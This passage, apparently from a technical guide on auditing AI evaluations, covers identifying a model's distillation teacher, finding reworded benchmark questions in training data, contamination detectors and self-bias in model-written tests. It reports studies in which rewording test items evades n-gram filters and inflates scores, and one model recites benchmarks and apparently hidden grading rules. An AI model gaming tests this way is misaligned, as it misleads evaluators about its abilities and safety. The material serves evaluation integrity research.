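| Candidate | Open model's loss | Wren's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
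| Larch | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Rowan | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Alder | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.02 |

Training improved Wren's prediction of Rowan's text by far the most, as one would expect if the training data came from Rowan. A comparison of raw losses would point to Larch instead, because Wren predicts Larch's text best, but the open model was already good at predicting Larch's text before this training.

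Raw likelihood failed in much the same way in the real experiments. Rawat and colleagues distilled three teachers (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B) into four small models, using two sets of mostly mathematical prompts. Of the 24 students, they kept the 19 that had improved on their starting point and tried to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. Raw likelihood picked the right teacher for 2 of the 19 students, fewer than random guessing would, while the reference-based score picked the right teacher for all 19.

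The method worked without the original training prompts, using prompts from the other mathematical set or even coding prompts. The signal also appeared very early in training. When Rawat and colleagues checked a student every 16 training examples, the true teacher already ranked first after 32 examples, whichever of the three it was.

Rawat and colleagues also tested the method on seven public models whose teacher was known to be DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven. This is better evidence than the results from the 19 students, because they hadn't trained these seven models and didn't know what prompts or filtering had been used.

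Several things can break the method:

- Hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its working before it answers. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the public models fell from 100% to zero. Many commercial reasoning models show only a summary of their working, so the method is at its weakest with some of the teachers that people most want to test for.
- A poor reference. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama model and taught by GPT-OSS, an instruction-tuned reference gave 100% accuracy, and a reference without instruction tuning gave zero.
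- Unusual prompts. When the teacher had followed a highly customised template while writing the training data, the method found it for only two of four students. Showing each candidate a few examples of the student's own writing first raised this to three.
- Rewriting. If one model writes the data and another paraphrases it, nobody yet knows which of them the score would favour.

### When the teacher may not be on the list

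Ranking candidates always produces a winner, even if none of them taught the student. To decide whether any distillation took place, Rawat and colleagues look at the winner's margin, its lead over the runner-up. In the Wren example, the margin is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. A large margin suggests that the teacher is on the list and a small one suggests that it isn't, but it is hard to know what counts as large.

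The researchers tested each of the 19 students with its true teacher on the list and again with the teacher removed, on both prompt sets, for 76 cases in total. The best threshold was a margin of 0.067, which classified 85.5% of the cases correctly. On 28 cases from the seven public models, the same threshold was right 53.6% of the time. Half of those cases had the teacher on the list, so answering "distilled" every time would have scored 50%. A threshold refitted to the public models was much higher (0.176 for one of them), so most of the errors were probably false alarms.

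With refitted thresholds, accuracy on the seven public models rose to 92.9%. But all seven have the same teacher, so the result shows only that a threshold works for new students of a teacher whose other students were used to set it. When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without any students of the teacher being tested, accuracy on their own 19 students fell to 60.5%.

The size of the margin seems to depend mainly on the teacher. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out long reasoning and leave a strong trace, while Llama-3.3 does neither. The ranking always put Llama-3.3 first for its own students, but its margin was large enough to count as a detection for only one of the seven. This explanation is tentative because the experiment had only three teachers.

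An auditor who suspects one teacher can set the threshold by experiment. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) does this with "shadow" models, 50 distilled from the suspected teacher and 50 not. The undistilled models' scores show how high a model can score without having been distilled from that teacher. Without the shadow models, a total score over many examples still separated distilled models from undistilled ones, but it gave no way to limit false positives. The method requires 100 training runs for each suspected teacher.

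A teacher's provider can also watermark its output in advance, by nudging the choice of words to leave a hidden statistical pattern that students pick up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) detected 96–100% of the distilled models for each of four teachers, at a p-value of 0.05 or less. The method can't detect distillation if the developer collected the training data before the watermark existed.

(For image classifiers and text-to-image models, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a comparable test, in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, that uses the student's weights.)

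### Students that have trained further

Developers often train a distilled model further before releasing it, or someone else does so afterwards. Jang and colleagues tested whether the teacher can still be detected after this training. They used twelve public models that descend from two of the R1 students. Ten had been trained further without any new text from R1, and the other two had been trained on more of it.

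On mathematical prompts, Rawat and colleagues' method found R1 in all twelve when the reference dated from before the distillation. It found R1 in three when the reference was the already distilled parent, because subtracting that reference removes the change the tester is looking for. A tester who downloads "the previous version" of a model as the reference could easily make this mistake.

Detection was less reliable on ordinary conversation prompts. Even with the right reference, the method found R1 in none of the twelve models on one set of these prompts and in four on another. The grammar classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues got nine of twelve right on mathematics but only one of twelve on conversation.

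Jang and colleagues' own method, SCOUT, found R1 in all twelve on every prompt set, using nothing but text. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, it counts grammatical patterns, but it averages them over many answers to build a profile of each candidate. It then corrects for the fact that some candidates' writing is close to everyone's:

$$Z = \frac{\text{student's distance from the candidate} - \text{other candidates' average distance}}{\text{spread of those distances}}.$$

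Suppose the student's distance from a bland candidate is 0.30, and other models average 0.31. With a spread of 0.05, the score is −0.2, which is unremarkable. If the student's distance from a more distinctive candidate is 0.40 and other models average 0.55, the same spread gives a score of −3. The distinctive candidate is the more likely teacher, even though the student is farther from it. When the two best scores are close, SCOUT abstains.

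All twelve models have the same original teacher, so this success may not extend to others. In a separate experiment with newly distilled students of three teachers, SCOUT detected the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and of 15 out of 19 trained on conversation. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, it did not wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It was less reliable when the list included close relatives of the teacher. That matters in a dispute over which version somebody copied, but less for circular evaluation, because a judge from the Rowan family is related to Wren whether Wren was trained on output from Rowan or from Rowan 2.

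In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to identify the family of a student model's teacher from the student's writing. They adapt a language model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and check which version best predicts the student's text. For each of six distilled models with known teachers, the correct family matched the most texts, with a share of 63–94%.

Ko and colleagues then applied the method to recent models with no reported teacher. Claude was the closest match for 94% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85% of those from both Kimi-K2.6 and GLM 5.2, while GPT was the closest match for 91% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They present this as a measure of resemblance and do not assume that anyone distilled these models. The method only chooses between three families, and a model could also pick up their style from AI-written text on the public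 web. If Kimi-K2.6 were the target model and a Claude model the judge, the result would be a good reason to add a second judge, but it would not justify drawing an arrow between the two on the lineage graph.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three cases in which nobody outside the developer knows which teacher the model learned from. They call this a preliminary exploration because they had validated the method only on models with a single teacher at the last stage of training. Real models may have several teachers at several stages, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

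The clearest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its preview version came out in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and the final QwQ-32B in March 2025. With the preview as the reference, R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both prompt sets. The preview is a close reference and the dates fit, so Alibaba may have used R1's output between the preview and the final release.

For DeepSeek-R1, the only reference available was a much smaller DeepSeek model. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top, which raises the possibility that R1 learned from one of them but doesn't show which.

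GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, has no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a far older model. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest among the candidate teachers. But both may have learned from o1, which is itself a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, which may be the only reason it ranked low. Rawat and colleagues describe the conclusion as highly uncertain.

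A second clue comes from typography. The o1 and o3 models use an unusual number of symbols outside the basic English character set. Rawat and colleagues took o1's answers and made a copy in which plain codes replace the symbols. They measured how much more a student had improved over its reference on the original than on the copy. The difference was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students distilled from o1, and at most 0.037 for models with no expected link to o1. It was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and between 0.32 and 0.83 for the GPT-OSS models.

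These gaps look damning, but they are several times larger than those of models that certainly learned from o1, so something else is probably contributing. One possibility is the age of the references. A recent model may handle symbols much better than GPT-2 XL does, whoever taught it. Rawat and colleagues treat the symbols as a cue that cannot stand alone. (One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research. That is worth knowing when a result concerns DeepSeek and o1.)

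### What each kind of access allows

The choice of test depends mostly on what the investigator can get from the suspect model.

| Access to the suspect | What else the test needs | Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The other model's weights | *Independence Tests for Language Models* | The two models share inherited weights |
| Probabilities | The parent's training data, in order | Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect derives from that training run |
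| Probabilities | An earlier checkpoint with its probabilities, and text from candidate teachers | Rawat and colleagues | The student probably learned from this candidate |
| Text only | The parent's probabilities | Zhang and colleagues | The suspect probably descends from the parent |
| Text only | Text from the parent and from good controls | Nikolić and colleagues | The suspect is closer to the parent than to any control |
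| Text only | Text from candidate teachers | Jang and colleagues | This candidate's grammar is unusually close to the student's |
| Text only | Text from candidate families | Ko and colleagues | The suspect writes most like this family |

The two tests with exact p-values give the most conclusive results, but they test for inherited weights. If a model was instead trained on another model's generated data, the investigator can only identify a likely teacher from a list of candidates.

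A negative result is much harder to use than a positive one. The true teacher may be missing from the list of candidates, or its reasoning may be hidden. Jang and colleagues also found that after enough further fine-tuning, none of the methods they tried could recover an earlier teacher. They state that failing to detect a teacher does not establish that the developer never used it.

A negative result can be weak evidence against distillation. With thresholds set on students of the same teachers, Rawat and colleagues' full detection test caught 13 of 19 students and raised no false alarms. If an investigator initially puts the probability of distillation at 50%, a negative result from a test with those error rates lowers it to about 24%. For a teacher like Llama-3.3, which the test caught in one case out of seven, the probability falls only to 46%.

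The investigator should therefore keep the placeholder for unknown training data on the lineage graph and note which candidates they tested, on which prompts, and with what access.

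## Checking whether training data carries the content of the test

When the lineage graph connects a test to a target model, the next step is to search the training data for the test's content. Word-for-word copies, such as the Omni-MATH problems that Caco-1.3M inherited from other datasets, are easy to find by matching text. Reworded questions are much harder to find, and models now reword a lot of the text that developers train on.

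### Why word-overlap filters miss reworded questions

Most developers screen their training data with an n-gram filter, which removes any document that shares a run of n consecutive words or tokens with a test question. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 and matched strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such filters work well on copied text, but one that needs ten matching words in a row will miss a question if a model has changed one word in every ten.

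Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much a developer could gain this way. They used a strong language model to reword test questions, rewording again any that a filter still caught, and trained small Llama 2 models on the results. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. A 10-gram filter caught none of the reworded questions in the three MMLU subjects they checked. This was an extreme case, since the models trained on the reworded test itself, 16 times over for MMLU.

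Their search of existing datasets is more relevant to ordinary synthetic data. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems (12.8%) in HumanEval, a Python benchmark. There is no sign that anyone meant to cheat, and some of the matches may be coincidences. For example, one exercise asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which anybody writing exercises for beginners might think of. Even if the match is a coincidence, a model trained on that exercise has already seen a version of the test question.

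Recent projects still rely on word overlap. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) audited web text that models had rephrased for training. In the worst configuration, a 10-gram check flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%), and the researchers concluded that contamination was negligible. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) checked its synthetic textbooks with 13-grams and removed 579 books, about 0.07% of the generated text. Both checks count shared phrases, so when a model was asked to reword its sources, we would expect a low count whether or not the test's content is present.

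### How a generator can pass on a test it has seen

When the source text contains test content, rewording it carries that content into the dataset. The generator could also add test content it has memorized, if the test was in its own training data.

Some public models were certainly trained on test content. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models that have had only their first stage of training) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in the right order, and reproduced a typo. Across all its output, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, including the reference answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. A developer who asks a model like ERNIE for Python exercises might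 well get HumanEval problems, perhaps slightly altered.

A model that can recite a test on cue does not necessarily pass it on through ordinary training data. The most direct evidence that this can happen comes from Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned two small teachers, a Qwen model and a Gemma model, on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 answers to general questions unrelated to GPQA, and students trained on those answers. All four students improved on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the teachers' training material, by 4.8 points on average.

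Extra training of any kind might have raised scores slightly, so the researchers repeated the process for one student, Qwen3-0.6B, with a teacher that had never trained on GPQA. The student stayed at its original 26.3%, compared with 31.3% after learning from the contaminated teacher. The researchers also trained students only on number sequences written by a teacher. Scores rose again, but more than half of Qwen3-0.6B's gain (2.0 of 3.5 points) also appeared with the clean teacher.

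This evidence is direct but not strong. Five points on 198 questions is about ten questions, and the standard error of a single score is about three points. Most settings had only one training run. Every student belonged to its teacher's family, and none had more than 4 billion parameters. The control gave a clearer result on ARC-Challenge, a much longer test of science questions, where the contaminated teacher's student beat the clean teacher's by 8.0 points. But that teacher had trained only on the benchmark's official training questions, which is allowed. The results therefore better support the claim that a teacher can pass on skill at a type of test through unrelated text. It is plausible but less certain that a teacher can also pass on the answers to particular questions this way.

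An earlier experiment produced far bigger effects. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) raised a tiny two-layer model's score on GPQA from 25.8% to 73.9% without training it on any GPQA questions. But their student model learnt from the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer, which contain much more information than text does. Someone who buys synthetic text from a company's model usually gets only the text.

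### Searching a training corpus by meaning

To find reworded questions, an investigator needs to compare what texts mean. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this on a large scale with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for semantic duplicates of test items, like the invented physics exercise about a falling bottle. The search had four steps:

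1. Turn every text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers did this for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.
2. Compare each test item's embedding $a$ with each training item's embedding $b$, using the cosine similarity $\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
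3. Keep the closest 0.1% of training items, and give 100 of these per test item and dataset to a Gemini model, which decides whether each is a semantic duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecks the ones it accepted.
4. Check the labels by hand. The researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves. The first Gemini model accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered the same task, and at most 5.5% of the pairs they considered different. It did miss 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

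Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate in the pretraining data for 75.9% of the 468 test problems from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems, and for every task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and stopped after 100 candidates. Looking beyond the closest match made a big difference, since that match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems.

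The figures call for more caution, partly because one wrong acceptance among 100 candidates is enough to count a problem as duplicated. The CodeForces figure therefore depends on how well the second Gemini model caught the first one's mistakes. The MBPP figure is safer because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. When the researchers had a model sort confirmed pairs by type, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements and shared only an algorithm. Near-verbatim copies and same-language paraphrases together made up 25.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 21.5% of the MBPP pairs.

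Someone who learns a standard algorithm on one problem and uses it on another has learnt something worthwhile, so it would be wrong to say that three-quarters of CodeForces had leaked. Researchers have long asked how similar a training question can be to a test question before it counts as a leak. Yang and colleagues found training and test questions in GSM8K that differed only in names and numbers, and left open whether that was contamination.

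Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs that each filter would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50 matching characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

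Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch. The same filters would presumably catch more duplicates in raw text. But published datasets have already been through the usual filtering, so a second pass with the same kind of filter will find very little.

Even exact copies of test questions can end up in training data unnoticed. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that the Olmo team used as a benchmark. Any n-gram filter would catch such copies, so presumably nobody had checked that dataset against ZebraLogic. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, which Spiesberger and colleagues attribute to the copies. They are probably right, but the previous training stage had raised the score from 18% to 28.4% without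 any copies. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### What duplicates do to scores

Finding duplicates doesn't show how much they raised the score. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" half), with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark, a different test from a similar field, to check whether any improvement was general.

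The third benchmark, besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, was MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program builds from logical outlines. The researchers made its semantic duplicates by writing new stories around the same outlines, or around slightly altered ones. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
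| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases with new categories and reordered clues | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 → 50.4 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
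| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the unseen half improved as much as the seen half, by about 20 points, so the model had evidently learnt how to solve this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization when a gain extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the most similar training texts that were not duplicates changed the MuSR score very little, so topic similarity alone doesn't explain the gain. The quality of the worked answers explains some of it. Scores reached about 86% with Opus 4.5 as the teacher and about 82% with GPT-4.1 mini.

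MuSR is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on it, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing. A model that does this poorly on a test may keep scoring near chance even if its reasoning has improved.

ZebraLogic gave mostly null results. Paraphrases made almost no difference, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered both halves by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest, tentatively, that so many changes took the puzzles and their worked answers too far from the real test. (Olmo 3 had also trained on about half of these puzzles already, so many of the "unseen" ones were nothing of the kind.)

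Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP by 7.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 on each score. It raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself. That looks like a general improvement in Python, which is the opposite of shallow generalization, so the evidence for shallow generalization comes mainly from MuSR.

Those experiments used nothing but duplicates, and real training data contains far fewer. The researchers estimated a natural rate from MBPP. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates of a given task, which comes to 4 in every 10,000. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In the contaminated version, 500 semantic duplicates took the place of ordinary examples, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the accuracy on the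 unseen half was:

| Model | Clean run | Contaminated run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

Part of the Olmo gap comes from the clean run getting worse. Its score fell from 57.4% after five passes, when the contaminated run scored no higher, to 51.0% after ten. The contaminated run's final score is only 5 points above the clean run's five-pass score. The Qwen results are better evidence because both clean runs improved over their starting points and the contaminated runs improved more.

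The experiment may also have used a higher share of duplicates than real training data contains. MuSR has no natural duplicates in the parts of the Olmo 3 corpus that the researchers searched, so they borrowed the rate from MBPP, a benchmark of very common programming tasks. MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. If each of MBPP's 257 test tasks had its own separate duplicates, at 4 in 10,000 training items per task, these would make up about 10% of all training data. More likely, a typical duplicate matches several tasks at once, and the total is lower.

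Spiesberger and colleagues also caution that they used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of added weights, and that full training might have larger or smaller effects. They expect commercial training data to contain more duplicates than Olmo's, because developers now produce rephrasings on purpose. They note that they could find these problems only because the Olmo team published its data, so it would be unfair to assume that Olmo is unusually contaminated. They also warn against reading the results as proof that models' abilities are an illusion.

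Developers could try to train a model on every common kind of task, which would make it useful even if it generalised poorly to unfamiliar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim, but they say developers should then openly state that they have given up the separation between training and test data. They also caution that even perfect coverage of familiar tasks may not equal the ability to handle new ones. How much this matters depends on what the score is for. If an assistant has practised every common type of invoice, a high score on common invoices describes it fairly. But people usually cite a safety score as evidence about situations that nobody thought to practise, so the ability to generalise matters there.

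### Detectors that examine only the model

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have built contamination detectors that need only the model. Many of them measure the probability the model assigns to a question or to its own answer, which should be higher if the model has trained on that question.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, along with worked answers from a stronger model. The best detector distinguished the questions used in training from the other half with an AUC of 89.1%, compared with 75.5% for a simpler detector based on the model's average loss.

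The researchers then gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions. The two figures dropped to 80.1% and 61.3%, and longer training lowered them further. The contaminated model still kept much of its unfair advantage, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through the same two stages without any test questions.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far any one answer can change the model. Without clipping, the loss detector's AUC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. According to their analysis, clipping makes the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on seen ones, and the detector depends on the difference between the two. Forgetting doesn't explain the effect, since further fine-tuning on clean data left the contamination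 just as detectable.

Detectors did even worse when contamination was the last step of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned already capable reasoning models on test questions, which raised one model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. The detector that had done best before now averaged 58.7%, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of the questions. This fits the MuSR results, where training on one half of a test raised scores on the other half just as much, leaving no gap for detectors to pick up.

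*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) introduces a detector that separated text seen in training from unseen text better than earlier detectors did on every public model in its main comparison. Its developers draw no conclusions from their Claude results, because the scores mostly reflected when Claude stopped continuing the text it was given. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), Song, Yan and colleagues look for models that do better on damaged questions than on intact ones, but this is an indirect sign of contamination, and they used only 100 questions.

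A positive result can still be convincing. ERNIE could hardly have produced whole HumanEval problems, including a typo, without having seen them. The same researchers found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated what appeared to be hidden grading rules, absent from its instructions, on 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with one for its predecessor. But a model that learnt from reworded questions has no original text to recite, so failing to recite a test is no evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release checkpoints from each stage of training so that others can test a model before later stages hide the evidence.

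### A procedure for checking the data

With access to the training data, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Search by meaning as well as by wording. The protocol in *Optimsyn* (2026) combines exact matching, 5-gram overlap and an embedding search. It is better to rank the closest training items for each test item than to set one similarity threshold for the whole test. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold that suited one MMLU subject missed reworded questions in another or raised many false alarms.

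2. Annotate a sample of the matches. Even among Olmo 3's closest matches, with a similarity above 0.8, some 15–40% were not duplicates. A model can do most of the labelling, preferably one unrelated to the generator, but people should label a couple of hundred pairs as well and publish how often the model disagreed with them. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained two smaller open models for this job, which matched the Gemini labels on 95–97% of held-out pairs.

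3. Add a control benchmark from the same field, one on which the target model scores well above chance. The most useful comparison is between versions of the model trained with and without the suspect data. If the data raises the test score but not the control, the model has probably learnt the test's format or its particular kinds of question.

4. Use fresh items. Yang and colleagues called for one-time exams, written after the model's training and then retired. New items built from the old template are not enough, because a model that has practised MuSR mysteries will do well on new MuSR mysteries too. New material can also overlap with old. In automated fact-checking, *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found less contamination with recent claims than with an older benchmark, but still a fair amount, mostly in reworded form.

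5. Report the duplicate count. This means stating how many test items have a duplicate, what counted as one and how many candidates were checked for each item, together with the score on the remaining items.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* rescores tests by counting every recited item as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last among the four models. This is harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of those items anyway. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing 47 models on original, rephrased and newly written questions. If that holds generally, contamination does less harm to rankings than to claims that a model has passed a fixed threshold, and safety claims often take this form.

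Suppose the makers of Wren, the invented office assistant, follow this procedure. They find that 40 of the 500 safety scenarios have a semantic duplicate among the 200,000 training conversations, and that Wren behaved safely in all 40. In the other 460 it behaved safely 440 times, or 95.7%, almost the same as the published 96%. The duplicates may still have raised both figures, because practice on those 40 scenarios may have helped with the rest, as it did on MuSR, and leaving them out cannot correct for that. A better check would be a set of scenarios, written by people, about asking permission in some other kind of work, such as booking travel.

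## Checking tests written by a related model

Searching the training data for a test that a model wrote last week will find little, but the test may still favor that model and its relatives. A model that must also supply the answers tends to avoid questions it can't answer. It also falls back on habitual topics and phrases, especially where its knowledge is thin, and it may handle those phrases better than other models do. In the invented Wren case, one such habit was that Rowan Mini's simulated user always replied.

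### Translation tests in Bemba and Aymara

Xu and colleagues measured this effect in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, four languages with little written material online. The instructions varied the topic, length and style to keep the texts diverse. All three models translated every text into English, and each model graded the translations of its own texts.

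The measure of self-bias compares ranks, where 1 is best. If $\theta_{i,o}$ is model $i$'s average rank on the test that model $o$ wrote and graded, and there are $n$ models, then

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o \neq i} \theta_{i,o}.$$

A negative value means that the model ranks itself better than the others rank it. The average ranks across the four languages were:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
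|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude's bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. Each model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on the other two. Someone who chose a translator using only one of these tests would have picked the model that ran it.

To isolate the effect of writing, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX, a translation metric unrelated to the three models:

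| Role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote and graded the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the tests was enough to produce nearly all of GPT's bias, but only a small part of Claude's. An independent judge would therefore have removed most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT's.

These figures use the other two models' rankings in place of an independent ground truth, and those models are biased too. When GPT moves itself up the ranking, it moves Gemini down, so Gemini can look self-biased even if it graded every model fairly. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their measure as relative.

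The study looked for the source of the bias in the texts themselves. When a model had to write a reference translation alongside each text, the texts became easier to translate. Gemini's Bemba texts had an average MetricX score of 2.73 with references and 8.49 without (lower is better). Gemini may have avoided writing what it couldn't translate, but texts that were easier in general would give the same result. The bias remained when the models wrote no references, so avoidance cannot fully explain it.

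Each model also repeated itself. Xu and colleagues measured how similar texts were by the short runs of characters they share, averaging the five closest matches for each text. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against one another and about 32 against the other models' texts, even though each covered a different topic. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated text in a loop, including one about mobile phones that repeats a single word dozens of times.

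Gemini's translation of that text reads normally, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own loops better than other models do. The evidence for this is thin, because their percentages imply that the loop survived in 47 of 52 Aymara translations by Gemini and in 49 of 52 by each of the other models.

There is better evidence that repetition matters. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive texts from each model with the 50 most varied, using MetricX as the judge. With the varied texts, the bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to +0.045 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, variety still reduced Gemini's bias, from −0.400 to −0.250, but it helped the other two much less, and Claude's bias was still −0.600.

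Self-bias is harder to measure in well-resourced languages. In Chinese-to-English translation, the average grades all fell between 5.5 and 6 out of 6, which left almost no room for a bias to show, so we can learn little from a small bias there. The results for translation from English into Bemba and Aymara are more informative, because those translations are presumably far from perfect. The bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction, and the three models' English texts were all similarly varied.

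### When the writer supplies the answer key

Unlike translation tests, most benchmarks have an answer key, which can contain the test writer's mistakes. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, including the answers. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided a model's accuracy on each test by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written test. If a model scores 72% on its own test and 66% on the human one, and the reference models average 60% on both, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.1, so the self-bias is 0.1. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

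Yuan and colleagues then let each model supply only one part of the test:

| What the model supplied | Bias, mathematics | Bias, language |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

(For the middle row, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded the questions and wrote the key, standing in for people. Two of the seven writers are also OpenAI models, so this was not a fully independent stand-in.)

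The answer key matters most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it gets a question wrong while writing the key and makes the same error during the test, the test marks the error as correct. Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average, models agree at least as often with their own keys as with one another's. For two models that give answer $y$ with probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$, the difference is

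$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \left(p_1(y) - p_2(y)\right)^2.$$

Suppose one model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Whichever answer is correct, each model matches its own answer key 58% of the time and the other's 42% of the time.

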